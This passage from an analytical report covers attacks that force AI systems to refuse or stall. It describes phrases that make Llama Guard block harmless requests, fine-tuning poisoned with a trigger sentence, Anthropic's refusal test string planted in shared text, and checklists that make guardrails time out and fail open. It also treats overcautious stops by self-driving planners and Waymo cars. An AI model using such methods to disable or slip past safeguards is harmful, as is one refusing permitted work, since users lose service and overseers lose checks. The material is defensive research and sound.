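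The attack was much less effective when the attacker had less access. An attacker who could only query the safeguard blocked about 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3, but 12% to 16% on GPT-4o. Phrases developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2 and 0.7% on GPT-4o. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons better, but they didn't test this, and its training data also differs from Llama Guard's.

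Newer versions of a safeguard aren't necessarily more resistant. Averaged over seven versions of the attack, the success rate was 76% on the original Llama Guard, 90% on the next version and 93% on Llama Guard 3. Two existing defences lowered the success rate, but only by making the safeguard much less accurate. One makes random changes to the request before checking it, and the other adds a protective phrase. In tests, safeguards with these defences caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

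An attacker can also corrupt the model's training. Zhang, Xiong and Mao retrained GPT-3.5 on ten examples of harmless requests paired with refusals, and it then refused 57.4% of harmless requests. When they instead used 20 examples that taught it to refuse only if an ordinary-looking sentence was present, it refused 77.8% of requests containing that sentence. GPT-4o refused 2.3% and 12.5%, respectively. The attacker must control the training data, but needs access to the user's computer only if they also have to deliver the sentence.

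### A test string that stopped whole sessions

The simplest known way to make a language model system refuse was to send Claude a fixed string published in Anthropic's documentation. The string always triggered the response that Claude's API gave when a classifier stopped a reply partway through, which was a refusal status code with no explanation. Anthropic included the string so that developers could check that their software handled this response.

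The string also worked when it came from someone other than the developer. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Claude would stop as soon as its input included the string, whether from a support ticket, a wiki page, an error log or one user's message in a shared chat. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of a blog to deter spam from language models, and published a screenshot of a chat that paused after Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to read one of the pages. The string didn't always work in Aphyr's tests, because its effect depended on how the page formatted it and Claude often read an older stored copy of the page.

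Refusals continued as long as the string stayed in the conversation history. A chat application normally resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so the classifier processed the string every time. Anthropic told developers in its documentation to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, and warned that they would otherwise get more refusals. In an application that didn't do this, one planted line could block a conversation until an operator stepped in. If the invented service had shared threads with ten requests a day each, an attacker who planted the string in 15 of them could have used up the reviewers' spare capacity every day without sending anything more.

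Frichette describes this as a flaw in how applications handled untrusted text, rather than a vulnerability in Claude. That is only partly convincing, because Anthropic itself had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer worked. Before the patch, a user could also put the string into their own session to stop an automated compliance review. An application that let work through when a review failed would then have let it through unchecked.

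Removing the string from the input was an easy defence because the exact string was known. Other text that triggers a classifier has no fixed wording, but it can persist in the same way. For example, a file can keep a Claude Fable 5 conversation on its fallback model.

### Earlier refusals make later ones more likely

Even if nothing in the history triggers a classifier, a record of past refusals can make the model itself refuse more. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven open models a history of up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. Then they asked for an ordinary task, such as checking a bank balance. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that five of the models refused:

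| Model | No earlier refusals | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 19.1% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The effect is far smaller than that of the test string, and in Qwen3-30B it is almost absent. The histories contained harmful requests as well as refusals, so the experiment can't show which made the models more cautious. Models might behave differently after a few false positives on harmless requests. A tester can find out by measuring refusals late in a session as well as at the start.

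Clearing the whole history removes the problem but makes the agent less safe. Sun and colleagues found that agents handle harmful requests worst at the start of a session. Llama-3.1-8B dealt safely with 5.7% of harmful requests when they came first, but with 57.8% after 20 ordinary tasks. All seven models improved, by 9 to 52 percentage points. An application that clears the history after each refusal keeps returning the agent to its least cautious state, and an attacker who can cause refusals could choose when this happens. Deleting only the refusal and the turn that triggered it avoids most of this risk.

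### Making a guardrail reason for too long

A guardrail checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Many guardrails are now language models that read the user's task, the proposed action and whatever the agent has seen, reason about the risk, and output "allow" or "block". Because the agent has to wait for this output, an attacker who makes the guardrail reason for long enough can stop the agent without changing the verdict.

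Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*From Shield to Target*, 2026) found a way to do this with text planted on a web page or in a file. Older attacks of this kind distract a model with a hard puzzle. They barely worked on a guardrail, because it treated the puzzle as material to inspect rather than a problem to solve. Its reasoning grew to only 1.1 to 1.2 times its usual length. The new attack gives the guardrail more of its normal work. The planted text looks like an unusually thorough safety checklist, and the guardrail works through it item by item.

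Zhou and colleagues developed the text on one open guardrail and tested it on eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. In most combinations of model and test, the reasoning became 13 to 63 times as long. A standard prompt-injection detector put the probability that the planted texts were injections below 0.1%.

The tests also covered complete agents. In a system of several agents that shared a guardrail, one case was enough to overload it. A single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as usual, and other agents, which had read nothing harmful, waited about two minutes for their own checks. For a coding agent, text in a project's README file made checks about 26 times as long on average. A task with 15 actions would need about an hour of checking instead of a little over two minutes, and the file would affect every later agent that read it.

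For the agent's user, waiting has the same effect as a refusal because the action doesn't happen either way. A time limit turns a long enough wait into an actual refusal. Suppose a check normally takes 1.3 seconds and the system blocks the action if there is no verdict after 30. An attacker who makes the check take 24 times as long forces an abstention, even if the guardrail would eventually have allowed the action. If the limit is doubled to 60 seconds, the attacker has to make the check last twice as long, but users also wait twice as long for each check that times out. Without a limit, waiting is usually worse than a refusal, since a refusal frees the guardrail for the next agent and lets the user try something else.

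Zhou and colleagues tested this with a shopping agent on ten tasks. Without an attack, checks took 1.3 seconds on average and the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, with no time limit on checks, they took 35 seconds and the agent completed four. When the system blocked any action whose check took more than 30 seconds, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. When the system allowed those actions instead, the agent completed six tasks, one more than without the attack. But in one of those six, it submitted payment details during a checkout in which 10 of the 11 steps went ahead unchecked because their checks timed out.

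With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could easily be due to chance. The unchecked payment is better evidence because it follows from the rule that a late check counts as approval. Limiting the number of words the guardrail may generate has the same weakness, since the system still has to fail open or closed when the guardrail reaches the limit before producing a verdict.

Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable guardrails would be more vulnerable because they follow the planted checklist more faithfully, but their results are mixed. On the shopping site, the attack slowed GPT-4o mini 28-fold but DeepSeek-R1, a model designed for reasoning, only 7-fold. Planted text alone was not enough to slow one guardrail, which its developers had trained to give a short analysis and a verdict. The researchers also had to force it to keep writing past its normal stopping point, which an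 outsider who can only plant text can't do. Training a guardrail to answer briefly therefore seems to be an effective defence, though a guardrail that reasons less may miss dangers that only show up when it considers several steps together.

An attacker can also slow the agent. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) led agents to a page with a demanding problem and instructions that kept them reasoning at length in later steps. The agents used up to ten times as many reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model generates) but completed their tasks with about the same accuracy. Li, Mu and colleagues count an early refusal as a success for the defender because it stops the waste of computing power, but it would also help an attacker who only wants to prevent the task. An operator therefore has to decide whether wasted computing power or unfinished tasks matter more before setting a rule that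 stops slow agents.

### Checks to make before and after release

A tester can measure all of these attacks on a copy of the system that includes its documents, templates and safeguards. Suppose the tester picks 100 common questions that the invented service normally answers and plants one document for each. Afterwards, 20 questions produce refusals, 8 produce fluent replies that contain no answer, and 2 time out. Coverage under attack is 70% on those questions, but a tester who counted only refusals would report 80%. The tester should repeat the test with reworded questions, and with documents developed on a different model, since a real attacker may not have access to this one. Finally, the tester should remove the planted text and check that the same sessions start working again.

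An application can help protect against planted commands by marking retrieved documents as untrusted data and using a model trained to distinguish data from instructions. StruQ's results show that this isn't enough when the document contains no command. The application can also run its safeguard separately on the user's request and on each document. If only a document triggers the safeguard, the application can drop that document and still answer the request. However, harmful content spread over several documents may look harmless in each one.

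If the model refuses after reading five documents, the application could ask again five times, leaving out a different document each time. If a single planted document caused the refusal, the model should answer when that document is left out, which shows which one it was. For the invented service's 500 daily abstentions, this would take 2,500 extra model runs, which would cost much less than human review. However, the refusal may have been right. If four documents recommend a drug and the fifth warns that it is unsafe for children, leaving out the fifth produces the answer the system should withhold. The application should therefore use the repeated attempts only to find suspicious documents, and leave the decision about the answer to a reviewer.

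Software also has to recognise refusals. The version of Anthropic's documentation that included the test string listed three forms: a status code when a classifier interrupts a reply, an error code when the input fails a check, and ordinary text when the model itself declines. An application that looks only for the status code would pass on the model's own refusals as answers. After a block, the application should remove the text responsible before it tries again or falls back to another model, because the second model would otherwise receive the same text.

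Anthropic and Frichette both recommend monitoring refusals, but an operator who tracks only the total can miss an attack. If abstentions are independent, the invented service's daily total of about 500 has a standard deviation of about 22, so a planted document that adds 150 would be obvious. One that blocks a question asked 30 times a day would not stand out from normal variation in the total, but it would raise abstentions on that question from one or two a day to 30. The operator should group refusals by question and by retrieved document, and set separate alerts for slow checks. To catch fluent non-answers, the operator can also ask the service a fixed set of questions every day and compare its replies with known answers, starting with questions that someone would have a motive to suppress.

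## Testing vehicles that stop when they are unsure

A driverless car that stops when it is unsure blocks the road for everyone behind it, whereas a language model that refuses leaves only its user without an answer. An outsider can also make the car stop just by putting something beside the road. Testers therefore need to know which harmless objects stop the car, and what happens when many cars stop at once.

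### A rule for when the car should keep going

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested behavioural planners, the part of a driving system that decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes. A crash is plainly a failure, but a car may have a good reason to stop, so the hard part of such a test is telling needless stops from sensible ones.

Wan and colleagues' solution is the planning invariant, a rule for when the planner should not give up. Each invariant specifies a driving situation, limits on where surrounding objects may be, and the behaviour required while those limits hold. For example, a car following its lane should keep driving if every nearby object is stationary and outside the lane. They based the limits on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. A box in the middle of the lane violates the limits, so stopping for it doesn't count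 as a flaw.

PlanFuzz searches for objects that stay within the limits but still make the car stop. It starts from a drive recorded in a simulator and adds objects at random. If an object breaks the limits, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest permitted place, for instance from the lane to just outside it. It then runs the planner and measures how close the planner came to stopping. For example, if a planner stops when the free width drops below 2.11 m, a layout that leaves 2.3 m is closer to causing a stop than one that leaves 2.6 m. PlanFuzz keeps the layouts that came closest, varies and combines them, and runs the planner again. The planner receives the exact position and size of every object, so sensor errors can't explain a stop.

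The search found nine flaws in three open-source planners: two versions of Baidu's Apollo and one of Autoware. Seven of the flaws were in both versions of Apollo, and the other two were in Autoware.

| Planner | What the car is doing | What interferes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following its lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car close behind | No lane change, so it may never arrive |
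| Apollo | Passing a blockage in the opposite lane | A vehicle or object in front of the blockage | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a blockage in the opposite lane | A box off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
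| Apollo | Crossing at a stop sign | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following its lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following its lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

At a four-way stop, Apollo reasonably waits for every vehicle and bicycle that got there first. But it counts any bicycle within 5 m of the centre of a lane as waiting, and even a highway lane is typically only 3.6 m wide. Apollo therefore waits indefinitely for bicycles parked on the pavement. Two of them were enough to keep the car stopped despite all of the planner's time limits.

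Starting from drives known to reveal the nine flaws, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each one. Placing objects at random within the limits took 208 seconds, and a standard testing program with neither the limits nor the measure of closeness found none of the flaws in 24 hours. But PlanFuzz can't prove that a planner has no other flaws, and it finds only some of the layouts that stop the car.

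### The cost of 40 centimetres of clearance

The first flaw in the table comes down to simple arithmetic. Apollo adds a clearance of 0.4 m to each obstacle and then checks whether the remaining width is enough for the car, which needs 2.11 m including its mirrors. Suppose someone places a box flush with each edge of a lane of width $w$. With a clearance of $b$ on each side, the planner treats the lane as blocked when

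$$w - 2b < 2.11, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w < 2.11 + 2b.$$

For $b = 0.4$, the boxes make the planner treat any lane narrower than 2.91 m as blocked, even though the lane is empty. Wan and colleagues give 2.7 m as the minimum width of an urban lane. A lane that narrow leaves the planner only 1.9 m of free width, and on a single-lane road the car stops permanently.

In a 2.7 m lane, the planner would find too little room even if each box stood 10 cm outside the lane's edge. The boxes can be up to 5 m apart along the road. A single box isn't enough, because it leaves 2.3 m.

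A smaller clearance would reopen narrow lanes. The last column below shows the risk, assuming that the car's estimate of its distance from an object can be wrong by 20 cm:

| Clearance | Boxes flush with both edges close lanes narrower than | A 2.7 m lane is | Smallest real gap after a 20 cm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 2.91 m | closed | 20 cm |
| 0.30 m | 2.71 m | closed | 10 cm |
| 0.29 m | 2.69 m | open | 9 cm |
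| 0.20 m | 2.51 m | open | 0 cm |

Reducing the clearance by a quarter, to 0.30 m, still leaves the 2.7 m lane closed because the lane is one centimetre too narrow. At 0.29 m the lane opens, and a car in the middle of it would have about 29 cm on each side, which is tight but passable at low speed. But the planner uses the same clearance everywhere, so on a wide road it could also pass a parked car at full speed with 29 cm to spare, just as someone opens a door.

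Wan and colleagues think only one of the nine flaws, in which a box stops Apollo from using the opposite lane, is probably a programming mistake that a patch could fix. They attribute the other eight to overcautious settings or rules, and warn that developers may already have tuned these for safety. They suggest varying the clearance with speed, since a slow car needs less room, but leave the design to future work.

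A planner could require 0.2 m of clearance plus 0.02 m for every metre per second of speed. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) it would need the present 0.4 m, but at 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) it would need just under 0.295 m and could pass between the boxes. The attacker would then slow the car instead of stopping it. This rule only helps if the planner tries a lower speed before it declares the lane blocked.

They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects. That seems less promising, because bins on collection day could form the same pattern as an attacker's boxes, and the car would still have to decide whether to drive on.

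Autoware was more cautious than Apollo. Because of its 1.2 m clearance, two boxes could block a single-lane road up to 4.35 m wide. In a simulation with the complete driving system, the car stopped about 10 m before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand along a 3.5 m lane in a car park, past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, and ran Autoware on the sensor recordings. It decided to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the flaw isn't an artefact of the simulator, although Autoware wasn't controlling the car in that test.

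Commercial planners may behave differently, and Wan and colleagues had no access to one. They cite a passenger's video of a Waymo car that got stuck for over ten minutes beside traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew had to come. The car's display showed the cones correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner was at fault, but they can't be sure.

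### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A search for roadside objects tests one car at a time, but the power cut tested a whole fleet of Waymo cars at once, along with the staff who answer the cars' requests for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests left some of them waiting in the road.

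Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. The company reported no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and began to speed up the return of its cars.

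The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours, nearly two per car. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the cars would have made fewer than one long stop for every four signals they crossed. Judged by the share of junctions it handled, the system did fairly well.

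It did much worse when judged by its effect on the city. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city received reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews at two fires. Stopped cars blocked public transport in seven of the incidents. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls lasted more than two and a half hours in total, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. So two human fallbacks were backlogged at once, including the one meant to clear the cars away.

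SFMTA acknowledges that the city keeps these records to run its services, not to evaluate driverless cars, and that it can't always separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. It believes the records miss many incidents. They also complicate Waymo's timeline, because firefighters who reached the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, had to move a Waymo car out of the way, though that car may have stopped for some other reason.

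Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. By Waymo's account, it suspended service nearly an hour after the surge. Suspending rides didn't clear the streets at once, and incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

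Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that other experts first suspected the power cut had interrupted mobile service. Waymo later blamed a backlog of requests, which fits better with the fact that most of the cars drove on after a delay. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceed capacity also contributed. Photographs showed Waymo cars blocking one another. If the first car in such a jam is tenth in the queue for help, answering the nine requests ahead of it may not get any cars moving.

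Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had too few remote agents or a bad system for queuing requests. Waymo (2026) reported in a post on remote assistance that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Estimating their capacity also requires the number of requests during the power cut and the time each answer took, and Waymo's filing gives neither.

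The power cut also exposed a weakness in planning by averages. An operator can share agents among many cars as long as the cars become unsure at different times, but the power cut made hundreds unsure at once. If a similar event made the invented service unsure about every request for one hour of an eight-hour day, its four reviewers would receive 1,250 cases, nearly two days' work. Stopped cars also create congestion, which causes more stops.

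### Making the cars act "more decisively"

Days after the power cut, Waymo announced an update that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. By the end of January, it could mark a whole area as blacked out, which reduces requests from that area, and had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

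The update removes some human checks when junctions are most chaotic. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the agents used to disagree with the cars. If they approved the car's plan in 999 cases out of 1,000, the checks prevented few mistakes and caused many delays. But if they overruled it in one case out of 20, the cars need a better way to recognise those cases before they proceed without asking. Waymo could work out how often agents overruled the cars from its own logs, and a regulator could ask for that figure.

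Human advice can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office investigated remote assistance at seven companies, all of which claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the office cites a federal investigation of an accident involving a Waymo car, and that investigation casts doubt on the claim. A quick answer from an overworked agent may therefore be worse than a slower one.

California's two regulators said in December that they were looking into the incident, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Neither appears to have published a formal finding since. Most of what the public knows comes from regulators' questions to Waymo. When Public Utilities Commission officials asked on 9 January how many cars had stalled, Waymo first withheld the number as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled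 robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed the number but not how long the stops lasted, which the commission had also asked.

City supervisors questioned Waymo again on 2 March. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the company apologised and described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. The city has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and exercises to test them.

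An update about power cuts doesn't help with other causes of uncertainty. On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it decided to stop offering rides before storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). This is close to what Koopman had recommended, and it keeps the roads clear, but passengers lose the whole service, including rides that the cars could have completed safely.

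### People who stop the cars on purpose

The power cut was not an attack on Waymo, but people have deliberately stopped driverless cars by simpler means. In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged San Franciscans to put traffic cones on the hoods of empty driverless cars. Fortune (2023) reported on the campaign, known as the "Week of Cone", shortly before a state hearing on whether Waymo and its rival Cruise could operate around the clock. Fortune (2024) later confirmed that the cones made cars stop.

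A car that can't tell what is on its hood should stay where it is, so a cone on the hood doesn't reveal a planner flaw in Wan and colleagues' sense. The remedy is to remove the cone quickly, not to make the planner less conservative. The attack takes few resources but grows slowly, because someone has to visit each car with another cone. By contrast, two boxes beside a narrow lane would stop every vulnerable car that came along, and nobody would be there to explain them.

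In July 2025, a software engineer named Riley Walz had 50 people go to San Francisco's longest dead-end street at dusk and order a Waymo at the same moment. Bedigan (2025) reports that the company shut down service in the immediate area, and Fortune (2026) reports that rides did not resume until the next morning. Walz fairly called it a denial-of-service attack, but the cars went where customers had asked, and the disruption came from the number of simultaneous orders rather than from cars stopping because they were unsure.

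These cases show that people will obstruct driverless cars for a protest or a joke, but not how easily an outsider could overwhelm the remote agents. Each cone affected one car and the 50 orders one street, while the power cut affected hundreds of cars across much of a city.

### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo's cars have made the opposite error. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely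 to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had restricted freeway rides in May after similar incidents, then made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. A recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* gives two possible reasons for the earlier incidents: the cars failed to recognise the zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The power-cut update concerned dark traffic lights, and there is no evidence that it contributed to the freeway incidents.

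The two reasons call for different remedies. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone isn't unsure about it, so making the car more willing to stop when unsure won't help. If the car recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else, its priorities are wrong. Simply making it stop more readily could be dangerous, since Wan and colleagues warn that emergency braking on a highway exit ramp is itself hazardous.

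Crash statistics aren't enough to show whether a car stops too often or too rarely. Nusca reports Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, which is strong evidence of safety on average. But the figure doesn't count cars that block an ambulance without crashing, and construction closures probably make up a very small part of those miles.

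A tester should therefore pair each scene where the car should continue with a similar one where it should stop. In the lane example, the first scene would have boxes 10 cm outside both edges of a 2.7 m lane. The second would have one of the boxes 80 cm inside the lane, leaving a 2 m gap that is too narrow for the car. An overcautious planner would fail the first scene and a reckless one would fail the second, so anyone who changes the clearance to pass one scene can see whether the planner now fails the other.

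The remote agents need a separate test. Axios reports that Koopman suggested Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its testing sites and invite city officials. In a drill, 100 cars could send help requests within ten minutes while officials call the emergency hotline. The operator would record how long each car waits, whether it is stopped in a traffic lane, and how long the officials spend on hold.

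## Training models so that abstention is harder to force

If tests show that attackers can easily force a model to abstain, its designer can try to retrain it. But many defences against altered inputs make forced abstention easier, because their developers counted every abstention on an altered input as a success.

### Scoring that rewards forced abstention

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained image classifiers to abstain as a defence and measured two kinds of error. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output for an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and let $x'$ be any version of the image within the allowed size of change. Then

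$$\text{natural error} = P\bigl(f(x) \ne y\bigr), \qquad \text{adversarial error} = P\bigl(f(x') \notin \{y, \text{abstain}\} \text{ for some } x'\bigr).$$

Training minimises the natural error, measured on original images, plus $\lambda$ times the adversarial error, measured on altered ones, where $\lambda$ sets how much attacks matter. Abstaining counts as an error on an original image but not on an altered one. A classifier that labels every original image correctly but abstains whenever a pixel changes would therefore have zero error of both kinds, even though anyone who can change one pixel can make it abstain.

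Laidlaw and Feizi argued that abstaining is much better than answering wrongly, because a diagnostic model can ask for further tests and a car can stop or ask a person to take over. That argument is reasonable if attacks are rare and every user has their own fallback, but it is a poor fit for cars that share a few dozen remote agents.

Their simplest method abstains on any image that lies too close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and call the smallest change that alters an image's label its margin. Out of 1,000 images, the classifier mislabels 50. It labels the rest correctly, but 30 have a margin below 2, another 120 a margin between 2 and 6, 100 between 6 and 8, and 120 between 8 and 10. The designer can let the classifier answer everything or make it abstain on margins below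 2:

| Rule | Originals mislabelled or withheld | Images an attacker can get mislabelled | Images for which an attacker can prevent a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Abstain if the margin is below 2 | 80 | at most 200 | 420 |

The attacker must push an image 2 levels beyond the boundary to get a wrong answer past the second rule, which is possible only if the image's margin is below 6. Forcing an abstention only requires bringing the image within 2 levels of the boundary, which works for any margin below 10. With $\lambda = 1$, the second rule does better under the old scoring, with 280 errors to 350, although it lets the attacker deny a right answer on 120 more images.

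### Charging for abstention on slightly changed inputs

Chen and colleagues repaired the scoring by adding a rejection loss $\ell(r)$, the charge for abstaining on an input that someone has changed by an amount $r$. For each image, the attacker picks whichever permitted change does the most damage, and the total robust loss is the average of that damage:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x') \text{ is a wrong label,} \\ \ell(r) & \text{if } f(x') \text{ is an abstention,} \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x') \text{ is correct.} \end{cases}\right]$$

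They used two kinds of charge, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The step loss charges 1 for abstaining on any change up to $\alpha_0\varepsilon$ and nothing above that. The ramp loss falls gradually:

$$\ell(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^t.$$

With $t = 2$ and a limit of 8 brightness levels, the penalty for abstaining is 0.56 on a change of 2 levels and 0.06 on a change of 6. Chen and colleagues reason that a good classifier should still recognise a slightly changed image, while abstaining may be the best it can do with a heavily changed one.

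Chen and colleagues' defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), starts with a classifier whose training included altered images, a method called adversarial training. CPR briefly attacks its own classifier on each new input and abstains if it finds a small change that alters the label. This is the same idea as Laidlaw and Feizi's margin rule, but Chen and colleagues tested it with attacks designed to force abstentions as well as errors. They set the size of the change so that CPR would abstain on about 1% of correctly classified, unaltered digits and 5% of correctly classified, unaltered photographs.

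The table compares CPR with CCAT, the older defence that rejected almost invisible changes, and with an ordinary confidence threshold on an adversarially trained classifier. The digit attacks allow changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, more than the 0.3 used in training. The attacks on photographs from CIFAR-10 allow 8 levels. "Small changes" are those up to a twentieth of the limit:

| Defence | Digits, abstaining on any change is free | Digits, abstaining on small changes costs 1 | Photographs, free | Photographs, small changes cost 1 |
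|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.245 | 0.994 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Confidence threshold (TRADES training) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| CPR (standard adversarial training) | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| CPR (TRADES training) | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.429 | 0.429 |

CCAT's score on digit images drops sharply when there is a penalty for abstaining on slightly altered inputs, while CPR's barely changes. On photographs, CPR reduced the loss by at least 12.8% under the attacks it was trained for, with every penalty tested. On digits, it did worse than several older methods when the attacks stayed within 0.3 and the ramp loss also penalized abstaining on inputs with larger changes.

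An attacker who can make large changes can still stop CPR. In a test that allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and counted every abstention as a failure, CPR with standard adversarial training correctly classified at most 12.3% of digits. With TRADES training, the figure was 0.4%. On photographs, it was about 45%.

Chen and colleagues' own theorem helps explain the difference. If CPR abstains on anything within $\delta\varepsilon$ of the boundary, an attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can prevent a right answer on any image whose margin is below $(1+\delta)\varepsilon$. For digits, CPR checks for label changes within 0.1, so the underlying classifier would have to withstand changes of 0.4. The adversarially trained classifiers failed on every digit when the changes were that large. For photographs, the band is narrower relative to the attack, so the classifier only has to withstand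 changes of about 9.4 levels instead of 8.

A lower penalty for large changes suits a designer who mainly wants to avoid errors, but not one with a review queue, because a review takes three minutes however much the attacker changed the input. The invented service could instead use a flat penalty of 0.1 for every forced abstention, since a review costs a tenth as much as an error. If an attacker could cause errors on 2% of requests and abstentions on another 60%, the loss would be 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. Without a penalty for abstention, the loss would be 0.02, which leaves out three-quarters of the damage. Even 0.1 is too low once the reviewers have more cases than they can handle.

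CPR also needs more computing power. For every photograph, it runs ten attack steps, each with a forward and backward pass through the network, plus two ordinary predictions. An operator who adds CPR to make abstention harder to force should check that the extra computation doesn't make the service easier to overload with an ordinary flood of traffic.

### Keeping the evidence stable under attack

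Instead of deciding when to abstain after training, Sournac and colleagues train the classifier so that an attack moves its confidence less. Their method, evidential adversarial training, has the network output an amount of evidence $e_c \ge 0$ for each class $c$. Adding 1 to each amount gives $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$, and the probability of a class is its share of the total:

$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

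Suppose the network finds 97 units of evidence for "stop" and none for two other signs. The values of $\alpha$ are 98, 1 and 1, so the probability of "stop" is 98%. If an attacker reduces the evidence to 7, the values are 8, 1 and 1, and the probability drops to 80%, which is below a threshold of 0.90. (Sournac and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal, and the system abstains when it is too high.)

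During training, a search program looks for the small change to each image that distorts the evidence most. The training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \beta\, D(\log \alpha, \log \alpha').$$

The first term rewards evidence for the right label on the original image and discourages evidence for wrong ones. The second term measures how far the attack moved the evidence, where $\alpha'$ is the values on the altered image and $\beta$ is the weight of this term. Because it uses logarithms, a drop from 98 to 49 counts as much as one from 10 to 5.

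Sournac and colleagues prove that if an input's uncertainty is further from the threshold than an attack can shift it, the attack can't change whether the system answers. This protects against both forced abstention and confident errors. But the training only makes large shifts less likely. Unlike a certifier, it doesn't guarantee a limit on the shift for any particular input, and inputs near the threshold remain vulnerable.

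On CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8 brightness levels, the new method ranked its errors better than the others:

| Training method | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy under attack | Average generalised risk under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% |

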